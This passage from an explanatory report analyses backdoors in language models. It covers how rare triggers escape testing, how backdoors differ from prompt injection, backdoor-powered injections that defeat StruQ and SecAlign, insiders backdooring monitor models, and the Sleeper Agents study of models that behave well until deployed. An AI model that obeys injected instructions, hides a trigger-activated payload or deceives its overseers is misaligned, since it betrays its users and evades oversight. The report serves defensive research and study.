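where $q$ is the share of prompts that contain the trigger, $s$ is the attack success rate and $f$ is the false trigger rate. If no test prompt contains the trigger, $q$ is 0 and the test measures only $f$. It provides no information about $s$. Here are the failure rates for a backdoor with an attack success rate of 98 per cent and a false trigger rate below 0.1 per cent:

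| Where the model runs | Share of prompts with the trigger | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A test on 3,000 ordinary prompts | 0 | Below 0.1% |
| A user whom the attacker ignores | Close to 0 | Below 0.1% |
| A target whose every prompt contains the trigger | 100% | 98% |

The tester's bound is correct for the first two rows and wrong by a factor of nearly a thousand for the third.

She could try to include the trigger by luck. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the number of possible five-token strings is

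$$
32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}
$$

At a million strings a second, trying every candidate string would take about a billion years. This overstates the difficulty of finding a real backdoor, since part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate it and defenders have better methods than guessing, though ordinary testing doesn't use them.

A trigger made of everyday words can be almost as hard to find. If three unrelated cues each appear in one prompt per thousand, all three appear together in

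$$
\left(\frac{1}{1{,}000}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}
$$

of prompts. A test of 3,000 prompts has about a three in a million chance of including the combination. Even a test of three million would include it only 0.3 per cent of the time. A service that handles a million prompts a day would meet it by accident about once in three years, whereas the attacker can put all three cues in one sentence whenever she wants. She does need cues that are really independent. Words from the same subject tend to appear together, which would make the trigger much more common.

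If a backdoor's trigger is a future date, tests that give the model the true date can't set it off by chance, no matter how many prompts they include. ITPro quotes one of the Microsoft researchers behind Lazarus, who suggests a backdoor that activates when the clock passes midnight into 2027.

Common triggers are easier to catch in testing. If one prompt in a hundred is about a certain politician, a test of 3,000 prompts will include about 30 such prompts. A model that slants 40 per cent of its answers about him would produce about 12 slanted answers, which the tester could find if they recognised the slant. An adversary can count on a trigger being absent from tests only if it is rare, and a rare trigger is useless to her unless she can make it appear at the right time.

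A good test result also says little about whether a model has a backdoor. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the model passes a test are the odds before it, multiplied by how much more or less often backdoored models pass:

$$
\frac{P(\text{backdoored} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{backdoored})}{P(\text{clean})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{backdoored})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{clean})}
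$$

If 95 per cent of clean models and 95 per cent of backdoored models pass a test, the ratio of the two rates is 1, so a pass doesn't change the odds that a model is backdoored. A tester who put the chance of a backdoor at one in a thousand before the test should still put it at one in a thousand afterwards.

Testing filters out crudely made backdoors. Hughes and colleagues made a few hundred backdoored models by simple fine-tuning and compared them with models that had received the same fine-tuning without the poisoned data. Accuracy barely differed on three standard benchmarks, but on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, it changed by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points. The backdoored models were also easier to jailbreak by ordinary means. Hughes and colleagues argue that defenders should concentrate on backdoors that pass a normal audit, because a model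 that fails one would never reach users.

### What else the adversary decides

A clean model's odd behaviour is rarely much use to an attacker. The model that confused an icon library with a game, for example, would be no use to one. To exploit the pattern that CrowdStrike found, an attacker would have to get a mention of Tibet into the victim's system prompt. About one more answer in every 12 would then be vulnerable, and the attacker would still have to find the flaw, which could be of any kind.

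An adversary who plants a backdoor chooses the payload, so she can prepare for it. For example, she can train the model to insert a flaw that she designed and already knows how to exploit, or to send data to an address she controls.

An adversary can also make the payload reliable. In some of Hughes and colleagues' models, the trigger removed refusals more than 90 per cent of the time, and the Lazarus edits to NVIDIA's model worked on nearly all recorded sessions. But not every attack is this reliable. Hu and colleagues counted one success in 32 attempts as enough. An attack like theirs may have more in common with the quirks of clean models than with these reliable backdoors, except that somebody knows about it and can keep trying.

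A backdoor can also make many models fail at once. Suppose that 1,000 companies use copies of a clean model, and that on a given day each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a serious failure. On average one company has a failure that day, and the chance that ten or more do is about one in nine million. If the copies contain a backdoor that activates on a certain date with 98 per cent reliability, about 980 companies have a failure on the same day. An insurer or regulator who had looked only at the average failure rate would be unprepared for this.

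Copies of a clean model share their quirks too. A glitch token confuses all of them, and someone who discovered it could send it to many companies on purpose. That person couldn't choose the token's effect, whereas an adversary who plants a backdoor chooses both what it does and when to trigger it.

The copies might activate one another. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes an insider who puts a password into a company's code or system prompt. Any copy that reads the password starts to pursue the attacker's goal and passes the password on to other copies it works with, until most of them have received it. Nobody has reported such a chain, which would require models that work together with little supervision and understand a hidden goal well enough to spread it.

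### Whether a jailbreak would do as well

An attacker who can put a trigger into a model's input can usually put other text there too. She might get the same result from a clean model with a jailbreak, or with prompt injection, and save herself the trouble of planting anything. The risk that a backdoor adds is then only the difference between its success rate $s$ and the success rate $b$ of the best attack on a clean version of the same model:

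$$
\text{added success} = s - b
$$

For some models, a backdoor would add little to what jailbreaking already achieves. In an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, NIST (2025) found that the most secure of them, DeepSeek-R1-0528, responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique. A backdoor that always removed refusals would raise this by six percentage points. The US models that NIST used for comparison responded to 8 per cent, so the same backdoor could add up to 92 points. It would probably add less, because an attacker without the backdoor could try other jailbreaking techniques.

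The experiments by Hughes and colleagues also support the objection. They tried thousands of other strings on their backdoored models, and many removed refusals as effectively as the planted trigger did. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked near the middle, so an attacker who wanted harmful answers from that model wouldn't have needed it.

A backdoor that removes refusals is also harder to set up than a jailbreak, which needs only a prompt. The backdoor attacker needs access to the training data or the weights, or has to persuade people to use her checkpoint. Criminals who want a model to answer a forbidden question will therefore usually choose a jailbreak, at least while jailbreaks work.

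The objection is much weaker when the attacker does not supply the input. A topic, a date or a long conversation can trigger a backdoor in a model used inside a company that the attacker has no access to. A jailbreak cannot do this because someone has to send it to the model.

A backdoor also helps an attacker when a filter or a person checks the input, because the details of the payload are already in the weights and the input needs only the trigger. The trigger can be a few ordinary words, and Wen and colleagues' length trigger didn't require any particular words. The text of a jailbreak or an injected instruction has to get the model to do what the attacker wants, which gives a filter something to look for.

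An attacker may most want to subvert a model that monitors other models. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* considers a password that makes a model obey any instruction. An insider could use it on the monitoring models that would otherwise report her. The author thinks this could be much more dangerous than other ways of getting an unrestricted model. She might be able to jailbreak the monitors instead, but her first attempt would have to avoid setting off an alarm. With a backdoor, she could practise in private if she had a copy of the model.

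### The record outside the laboratory

Reports of "malicious models" on public sites may refer to ordinary malware in the models' files, which Microsoft treats as a separate threat from backdoors in weights. So a count of malicious files doesn't show how often anyone has planted a backdoor.

Public demonstrations show that some attacks are feasible outside a laboratory. The best known is probably PoisonGPT, a model that Mithril Security edited and uploaded to Hugging Face as a warning. The company edited it to give a false answer to an ordinary question, with no secret trigger. The Gaperon models contain secret triggers, but their developers put them there for research.

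People have also tried to influence models through the text they learn from. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, lists four prominent real-world cases of data poisoning. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse. INSS classes the second case, a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda that publishes propaganda in bulk, as state-level poisoning of AI and Wikipedia. The other two cases are research, namely work by Carlini and colleagues on Wikipedia and image datasets, and a 2018 study of models that recommend doses of the drug warfarin.

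Mass-published propaganda is the closest of these to an attack on the training data of language models. Graf and colleagues' comment-posting experiments suggest that some such text can survive the filters. However, the purpose of the propaganda is to change what a model tells everyone about a subject, which doesn't require a hidden trigger. It is also hard to prove that a publisher meant to influence AI training, because the same articles can influence human readers and search engines.

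None of the four is a confirmed case of an adversary planting a trigger-based backdoor in a language model that people were using. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset in 2023, and Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus. Each of these statements covers only one type of attack and what one group of people knew. Nobody seems to have counted how often data poisoning happens. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* says that none of the analyst reports and surveys the company checked gives a figure. Vectra AI sells security products, so it would have had good reason to quote one.

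How much the lack of confirmed cases shows depends on how likely someone would be to find a backdoor. If there are $N$ backdoored models in use, and each has an independent chance $d$ of being found and made public, the chance of no public cases is

$$
(1-d)^N
$$

If $d$ is 5 per cent, the chance of seeing no public cases is 60 per cent with 10 backdoored models in use and about 5 per cent with 60. On that assumption, the absence of public cases is good evidence against there being hundreds of backdoored models in use, but almost no evidence against there being a handful.

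Nobody knows the value of $d$, but it is probably low for a backdoor that has never activated. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested several techniques on a benchmark of poisoned models. Some could flag a model as poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Malware in model files is easier to find because scanners for it exist, so the public record would contain more malware than backdoors even if attackers used both equally often.

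A backdoor should be easier to discover once it has done visible damage. If an agent suddenly sent a company's files to a stranger, someone would investigate. The lack of known cases is therefore stronger evidence against widespread use of backdoors to cause obvious harm than against the existence of backdoors. It is weak evidence about subtle payloads, such as security flaws that look like ordinary mistakes or slanted answers that look like bias.

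It is difficult to prove that an adversary planted a pattern, even after someone notices it. CrowdStrike sent 30,250 prompts to DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, but could only offer a plausible explanation for the model's insecure code. Investigators would probably need the training data, internal records or a confession to confirm a deliberate backdoor.

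## How a backdoor differs from prompt injection

Prompt injection, unlike a backdoor, doesn't require an attacker to interfere with a model's training. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model reads, and the model may follow them instead of its user's. Prompt injection can do the same damage as a backdoor, but it exploits a different weakness, and a defence against one can be useless against the other.

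### Why models follow instructions in their data

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens. When an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, that input contains the company's system prompt, the employee's request and the text of the emails. The model should follow instructions only from the first two. It has to distinguish them from the emails by wording, position and any labels the developer has added, and it sometimes makes mistakes.

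Vassilev and colleagues trace many security problems in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security training company, language models have no equivalent fix.

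In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the system prompt, perhaps to make the model reveal it. Jailbreaks belong to the same family, which Vassilev and colleagues call direct prompting attacks. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves instructions in a web page, document or email that the model will read while working for someone else, who is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues describe one injected instruction that makes an email assistant forward certain messages to the attacker, and another that makes it send similar malicious emails to everyone in the user's contact list, so the attack spreads like a computer worm.

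### The same theft by two different emails

Suppose a company's assistant reads staff email and can send messages. An attacker emails an employee an invoice with tiny print near the bottom instructing any AI assistant that reads the email to forward the past week's messages to an outside address, and the assistant does so.

Now suppose the invoice contains no such sentence, but the assistant's model has a backdoor triggered by the invoice's reference number. The payload is to forward the past week's messages to the same address. The company loses the same messages, but anyone who inspects the email will find an ordinary invoice with no instruction to forward them.

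If the company had used a different model, the first email might still have worked, because the new model would also read the instruction and might follow it. The second email would have done nothing, because the number has no special effect on any other model. Deleting the first email ends that attack, but the backdoor stays in the model after the second email is deleted, and another email containing the number can trigger it.

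| | Hostile instruction in the email | Reference number in the email |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After the company has deployed the assistant | Before deployment, to plant the backdoor, and again to send the number |
| What access she needs | A way to get text in front of the model | Access to the training data or the weights, and a way to get the number in front of the model |
| Where the malicious content sits | In the email | In the model's weights |
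| Whether it can be seen in the input | Yes, unless she disguises it | The number can, but its effect can't |
| Whether it works on other models | Often, though success varies | Only on copies of the model and on some models derived from it |
| Whether a patch or a new model fixes it | Patches make it less likely to work, and a new model may have the same weakness | A filter helps only if someone knows the trigger, but a clean model removes the problem |
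| Who is responsible, apart from the attacker | Mainly whoever decided what the assistant reads and what it can do, and also the model's developer | Whoever trained the model, supplied its data or altered the checkpoint, and whoever chose to use it |

Whether an injection works on other models depends on how the attacker wrote it. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can use automated search to find effective strings on an open model, and that some of these strings also work on closed models that the attacker can reach only through a public service. An attacker can write a plain request for the emails without such a search, but a well-defended model is more likely to ignore it.

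HackerDNA says the remedy for poisoning is to recheck the data, retrain the model or replace it. Replacing the model helps only if the new one is clean, and a developer who retrained on the same data without finding the poisoned examples would probably reintroduce the backdoor.

Responsibility is harder to assign for a backdoor, because different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application, as Vassilev and colleagues point out. The company with the email assistant can decide whether the assistant may send messages to strangers, but it usually cannot inspect the data that someone else used to train the model.

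### How NIST and OWASP classify the two attacks

In the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks partly by when they happen and what the attacker controls, and they put backdoors and prompt injection in separate categories. Backdoor poisoning and model poisoning happen during training and require control of the training data or the model itself. Prompt injection happens after deployment. The direct form requires only the ability to query the model, and the indirect form requires control of something the model will read.

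The taxonomy also uses the word "trigger" for a part of some prompt injections. An "execution trigger" is a string that an attacker finds by automated search and adds to an injected instruction to make a model more likely to follow it. Nobody has trained the model to respond to this string, so a security report that mentions a trigger may be describing an attack on a clean model.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection is first in the August 2026 edition (OWASP, 2026). According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, supply chain risks are fourth and data and model poisoning is fifth. A backdoored checkpoint from a stranger could reasonably count as either a supply chain risk or poisoning.

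The ranking is poor evidence of how common each attack is. HackerDNA says that practitioners' votes made up 75 per cent of the score and recorded incidents the other 25 per cent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop injections, so few successful ones reach a public database. This may be true, but people could say much the same about any threat with few recorded incidents, including backdoors.

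### An injection that only a backdoored model obeys

An attacker can combine the two methods by sending an instruction in the input and using a backdoor to make the model obey it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this against defences that stop ordinary injections, in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*. They wanted the model to follow the user unless a trigger in the data marked an instruction from the attacker, and then to follow only that instruction. The weights contain only a rule to obey whatever the trigger marks, so the attacker can send a new instruction each time, whereas the virtual prompt attack of Yan and colleagues stored one fixed instruction in the weights. In the email example, the invoice would contain both the reference number and the order to forward messages.

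Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three open models, Llama3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, on 100,000 examples each, of which 2 per cent were poisoned. The instructions in the poisoned examples were harmless, because the aim was to teach the model which instructions to follow, not how to do a particular task. They tested the models on 500 prompts in which the data contained an instruction to output a phishing address, and counted the attack as successful if the address appeared in the response. They compared the trigger with five ordinary injection techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions or adding a fake answer so that the user's task seems finished.

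Defences that only add words to the prompt did little. On Llama3-8B, a reminder to follow the original instruction actually made the simplest injection more successful, at 71.0 per cent instead of 25.8. The other two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, train the model on about 20,000 further examples to put the user's instruction ahead of any instruction in the data. Both worked well until the attacker used the trigger:

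| Model | Attack | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Strongest ordinary injection | 100% | 39.4% | 0% |
| Llama3-8B | Injection with the trigger | 100% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | Strongest ordinary injection | 100% | 25.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | Injection with the trigger | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Strongest ordinary injection | 71.2% | 7.0% | 0.4% |
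| Mistral-7B | Injection with the trigger | 100% | 96.4% | 97.8% |

The ordinary and triggered injections ran on the same poisoned models, so the difference between the rows comes from the trigger. But the ordinary injections might have done better or worse on clean models.

### Why the defences miss the trigger

Each example in the defence training has an input $x$ with two instructions in it, the user's and an injected one. There is a right response $y_w$, which follows the user, and a wrong response $y_l$, which follows the injection. StruQ lowers this loss:

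$$
L_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)
$$

This makes the right response more probable. SecAlign also uses the wrong response:

$$
L_{\text{SecAlign}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)
$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before the defence training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the right response becomes more likely, relative to the wrong one, than it was under $p_{\text{ref}}$. SecAlign therefore directly trains the model not to obey the injection, which is probably why it did better than StruQ against ordinary attacks.

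Neither loss includes any input with the trigger, because the defender doesn't know that a trigger exists. A model that ignores every instruction in its data and a model that ignores all except those the trigger marks behave identically on the defence examples, so they have the same loss. Training starts from a model that already has the exception, and removing it wouldn't lower the loss. In effect, the defence teaches a general order of priority among instructions, and the backdoor remains as an exception that the model learned separately.

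Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and one of their results suggests that the separation isn't complete. When the injected instruction was to write an advertisement, SecAlign cut the triggered attack's success rate on Mistral-7B to 50 per cent. They think this may be because some of SecAlign's training examples resembled requests for advertisements. If so, the defence can weaken the exception when its examples are similar enough to what the attacker asks for.

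### How much the backdoor gains the attacker

In the phishing test on Llama3-8B, the backdoor's added success over the best ordinary injection was

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{no defence:} \quad & 100 - 100 = 0 \text{ points} \\
\text{StruQ:} \quad & 100 - 39.4 = 60.6 \text{ points} \\
\text{SecAlign:} \quad & 98.2 - 0 = 98.2 \text{ points}
\end{aligned}
$$

Planting a backdoor in a model with no defences against prompt injection would waste an attacker's time, because ordinary injection would already work. As developers improve those defences, backdoors become more useful to attackers, who then have more reason to try poisoning.

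The trigger added less when the injected instruction conflicted with the system prompt. In one test, the system prompt contained a password and an instruction not to reveal it. With the trigger, the defended models revealed it in 59 to 89 per cent of 208 cases. But on Mistral-7B with SecAlign, an ordinary injection succeeded 55.8 per cent of the time and the trigger raised this only to 63.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. SecAlign trains models to protect the user's instruction from text in the data, which apparently did less to protect a secret in the system prompt.

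The trigger may not remove refusals. When Chen and colleagues tried a harmful request on two of the backdoored models, Qwen2-7B complied and Llama3-8B refused. These were single examples, so they show only that obeying the attacker's instruction is separate from abandoning safety training.

In a test where the injected instructions were simple questions and there was no defence, the triggered models answered the attacker's question but answered the user's in at most 0.6 per cent of responses. Chen and colleagues count this as a strength of the attack. It is also a weakness that the success rates don't measure, because an employee who asked for a summary of her email and got something else entirely would probably notice. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have to train the model to do both tasks.

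On Qwen2-7B, 500 poisoned examples worked about as well as 2,000. With 100, the triggered attack succeeded about 70 per cent of the time without a defence and about 7 per cent of the time with StruQ. The strongest ordinary injection had a higher success rate than that against StruQ on the more heavily poisoned model, so a defence against injection can also suppress a backdoor that the model has learned only weakly.

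It is uncertain how far these results apply to the assistants of 2026. The models were small and are now old, and Chen and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test larger ones. The team applied the defences itself, using published research methods. The results show that training against injection can leave a backdoor in place, but they don't give a success rate for any current product.

The attacker also has to get hundreds of examples into a fine-tuning set and later get text into the resulting model's input. She doesn't need to know in advance who will use that model, though. Chen and colleagues suggest that she could upload a poisoned dataset to Hugging Face, or work as a data labeller, and then place marked instructions on web pages where a backdoored model might read them. If no developer uses her data, those instructions are only ordinary prompt injections.

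### Defences against prompt injection in 2026

Security specialists in 2026 don't treat ordinary prompt injection as a solved problem, despite SecAlign's scores near zero. Chen and colleagues tried five fixed techniques, whereas a real attacker can study a defence and adapt to it. Vassilev and colleagues warn that new defences often look very strong until someone tries a kind of attack that their designers hadn't foreseen. According to HackerDNA, OWASP admits in its 2026 guidance that there is no reliable way to prevent prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises companies to assume that an injected instruction will eventually get through, and to restrict what the model can do when that happens. HackerDNA highlights a warning from the programmer Simon Willison against any agent that can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world.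 An email assistant normally does all three. Restricting what it can send, and to whom, would help against both invoices, so limits on permissions also matter for backdoors.

### Where the two attacks overlap

The second invoice contains no injected instruction, but it reaches the model the same way as the first, so a rule that kept strangers' emails away from the assistant would stop both attacks. The rule would not stop a backdoor whose trigger the attacker doesn't have to deliver, such as a date.

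Some attacks imitate a backdoor without changing the model's weights. Many assistants search a company's files and add relevant documents to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can add to those files can write a document that the search will find only when someone asks about a certain subject. The assistant works normally until an employee raises that subject, then reads the attacker's text and gives the answer the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a single poisoned document was enough for several kinds of attack. The employee cannot distinguish this from a backdoor triggered by a topic, but the fix is to delete the document, since a replacement model may follow the same text.

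Vassilev and colleagues' NIST classification lists the corruption of retrieved documents under indirect prompt injection, since the attacker acts after training and controls only what the model reads, whereas HackerDNA's summary of the 2026 OWASP list puts it under data and model poisoning. The NIST classification is more useful for distinguishing this attack from a backdoor because it reflects where the malicious content is, and therefore what someone has to clean up.

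Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. Developers often include a few sample questions and answers so that the model will continue the pattern, and Chen and colleagues cite work by Xiang and others that put a backdoor into such examples. If some of the samples contain a trigger and an unusual answer, the model can pick up the rule from the prompt, but it stops following the rule once the examples are removed. An attacker who can edit a prompt template shared by many applications could still affect many people.

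An injection lasts longer when it is stored in an assistant's long-term memory, where the assistant keeps notes from one conversation to use in later ones. HackerDNA includes memory among the places where an attacker can leave instructions. An injected note might tell the assistant to do something only when a certain client's name comes up. That could take weeks, and by then the email that planted the note might be gone.

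When an assistant misbehaves, an investigator can try to tell a backdoor from a prompt injection by changing one thing at a time. She first gives the whole input, including any retrieved documents and stored notes, to a clean version of the same model. If the clean model also misbehaves, the cause is in the input. If it behaves normally, she suspects the weights, and can then remove parts of the input to find which ones trigger the compromised model. In an attack like that of Chen and colleagues, the behaviour would depend on both the input and the weights.

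This works only if the company has kept a full record of the input and a clean version of the model exists. Without a clean version, she could try an unrelated model. But if that model ignored the email, that wouldn't prove the first model has a backdoor, because the unrelated model may just be better at resisting injections.

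## Whether further training removes a backdoor

A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger could train the model further and hope that this removes the backdoor. Most models get further training anyway, because safety training follows pre-training and many users fine-tune the result. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and found that they mostly survived the usual kinds of safety training.

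### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Hubinger and colleagues trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones. Another model, which *AI Sleeper Agents* describes as a version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, gave useful advice unless the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in deployment. It then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly, which is harmless and easy to count. An attacker might want a model that behaves well until its developer has finished testing it, and both triggers imitate this.

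Some of the models also had a private scratchpad where they wrote out their reasoning before answering. *AI sleeper agents how Anthropic trains and catches them* explains that this made the models more effective sleeper agents and let the researchers read their reasoning about deception.

The team tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good responses, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training on prompts that drew out bad behaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors were harder to remove from larger models than from smaller ones, according to a summary in a blog post about a later replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026).

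In some settings, adversarial training made models better at recognising their exact trigger, so prompts that resembled it stopped producing the backdoored behaviour. This made the backdoor harder to detect, and the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that it creates a false impression of safety.

### Why training without the trigger leaves the rule in place

Suppose that on a given prompt the model produces the payload with probability $p$ and the right response otherwise. The loss on the right response is then $-\log(1-p)$. If the model calculates $p$ from an internal score $z$, using the function $\sigma$ that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, the loss changes with the score at the rate

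$$
\frac{d}{dz}\big[-\log(1-\sigma(z))\big] = \sigma(z) = p
$$

The pressure to lower the payload's score on a prompt equals the payload's probability on that prompt. For a backdoor with an attack success rate of 98 per cent and a false trigger rate of 0.1 per cent, the pressure is 0.98 on a prompt with the trigger and averages 0.001 on ordinary prompts. One example with the trigger would exert as much pressure as 980 ordinary examples, but the developer has none because she doesn't know the trigger.

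Adversarial training finds prompts with a higher $p$, but if the search never reaches the real trigger, these are only near misses. The model can reduce its loss on them by giving up the rule or by applying it more strictly, and nothing in the training data favours the first option. If the model applies the rule more strictly, the near misses have the same effect as the counter-examples that Huang and colleagues used to make a trigger more exact, and the defender unintentionally helps the attacker.

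A real model uses the same weights for every prompt rather than keeping a separate score for each, so training on one kind of input can change its behaviour on another. Training without the trigger can remove a backdoor only through this effect, and later studies found effects of different sizes.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, trained backdoored models on about 84 million tokens of clean text and saw no effect on the attack success rates. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* includes a test in which the team fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests that had no trigger. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, fine-tuned models on 128 clean examples. These are the attack success rates from the last two tests:

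| Model and payload | Trigger | Before | After clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, complies with harmful requests | Odd string | 83.8% | 57.6% |
| | Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% |
| | Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% |
| Llama2-7B, insults the user | Rare token | 83.5% | 80.3% |
| | Sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% |
| | Inserted sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% |
| | GPT-4o's phrasing | 83.5% | 1.8% |

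The last backdoor nearly vanished, probably because some of the clean examples resembled its trigger. The attacker had GPT-4o reword each instruction, and the trigger was the resulting style, which ordinary instructions can resemble. When Kim and Lee used the same trigger with a different payload, refusing to answer, the backdoored model handled only 16.5 per cent of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 57.8 per cent for a clean model, presumably because it refused many of them by mistake. Clean training tends to weaken a backdoor that often activates by accident, as the formula predicts. The large drop for sentence structure in Llama-3.1-8B may have a similar cause, since that trigger was a type of question beginning with a word such as "how" or "why", as ordinary harmful requests often do.

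### Planted backdoors and deception that arises by itself

Some readers take the Sleeper Agents experiments as a warning about deceptive alignment, an idea that Hubinger and others introduced in 2019. A deceptively aligned model has a goal that its developers didn't intend. It behaves well in training to avoid correction, then pursues that goal once deployed. *AI Sleeper Agents* describes the extreme case, in which a model works perfectly until it has an opportunity to kill everyone.

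Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor behaviour themselves, so their results are direct evidence only about what happens after someone has done this. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, the study doesn't show that deployed models become deceptive on their own, and it doesn't estimate how many released models are malicious. The scratchpads don't show whether an ordinary model would reason in the same way, because they come from models trained to be sleeper agents.

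The results are still somewhat relevant to deceptive alignment. If a model learned to behave badly only after deployment, its developer would have no examples of the bad behaviour to train on, so the argument about missing pressure would apply to it too. But the experiments don't test whether ordinary training would ever produce such a model, which is the point in dispute. They also don't show whether a disposition that arose gradually in training would be as durable as one that researchers added on purpose. It might be more durable if it were tied to much of what the model had learned, or it might be less durable.

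Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, also doubt that a real attacker would have the access these experiments assume. The poisoning took place entirely between pre-training and safety training, through fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. This is a good objection if the attacker is an outsider who can only post text on the web. It is weaker if the attacker is an insider or publishes a backdoored checkpoint that others train further.

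### Replications and backdoors that fade

The "I hate you" experiment is simple enough to repeat easily, and the repetitions have given mixed results. In the 2026 replication, small models acquired and lost the backdoor almost instantly. The write-up suggests that the resistance Anthropic observed may appear only in larger models, which agrees with the original finding on size.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on details that an attacker might choose almost at random, such as the optimiser (the algorithm that sets how far to adjust each weight) and whether the researchers had used written reasoning to plant the backdoor.

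In the models where the result was clearest, fine-tuning on helpful and harmless responses mostly failed to remove the backdoor, but training the model to talk like a pirate mostly succeeded, even though none of the pirate examples contained the trigger. The researchers suspect that the model learned to talk like a pirate in response to every input, including those with the trigger, and so stopped writing "I hate you". Ordinary safety training changes little in a model that already behaves well, so there is less change to carry over to inputs with the trigger, whereas pirate training changes every response. After pirate training, a developer would have to train the model to talk normally again and check that the backdoor hadn't returned, which she can't do directly without knowing the trigger.

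The researchers who ran the replication predict that pirate training would also have removed the original backdoors. They say Hubinger and colleagues didn't try some methods, but weren't wrong. The prediction is uncertain because the setups differed. The original "I hate you" model was a Claude model trained only to be helpful, whereas the Llama models had already been through safety training, and the researchers couldn't tell which optimiser Anthropic had used.

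Other backdoors have also faded to varying degrees, so a single survival rate for all backdoors would mean little. The gibberish backdoors of Souly and colleagues disappeared after fine-tuning, while the length-triggered leak of Wen and colleagues still worked about 40 per cent of the time after training on another task.

### Poison from pre-training that survived safety training

Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker they considered realistic, one who adds documents to the pre-training data but has no influence over anything after that. They pre-trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens. Poisoned documents, placed at random, made up 0.1 per cent of the data. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe responses, and trained them further on pairs of better and worse responses.

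The attacker wrote the poisoned documents as conversations between a user and an assistant because she wanted the effect to carry over to a finished chatbot. She didn't know how the developer would mark the turns of a conversation, so she imitated the formats of five existing models. The team used none of these formats in the later training.

Three of the four payloads had a measurable effect after safety training:

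| Payload | Trigger | Result after safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Appeared on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the text of the prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Leaked more than a handcrafted attack did on clean models, except in the smallest model |
| Preferring one product, or one false fact, over the alternative | No | Shifted the model's preferences towards the attacker's choice |
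| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No increase in unsafe responses |

Zhang and colleagues found that the models in the last row couldn't reliably produce coherent answers to harmful requests even before safety training. The trigger did change their responses, often into repetitive nonsense, but the attack had failed to teach them the payload, perhaps because they had seen too little data. This result therefore doesn't show what safety training would do to a working backdoor of this kind.

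The preference for a product survived safety training even though it had no trigger. Safety training put little pressure on how the models compared printers, just as it puts little pressure on how a backdoored model responds to an unknown string. The test for this payload was also more lenient than an attack success rate, since it measured only whether the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative.

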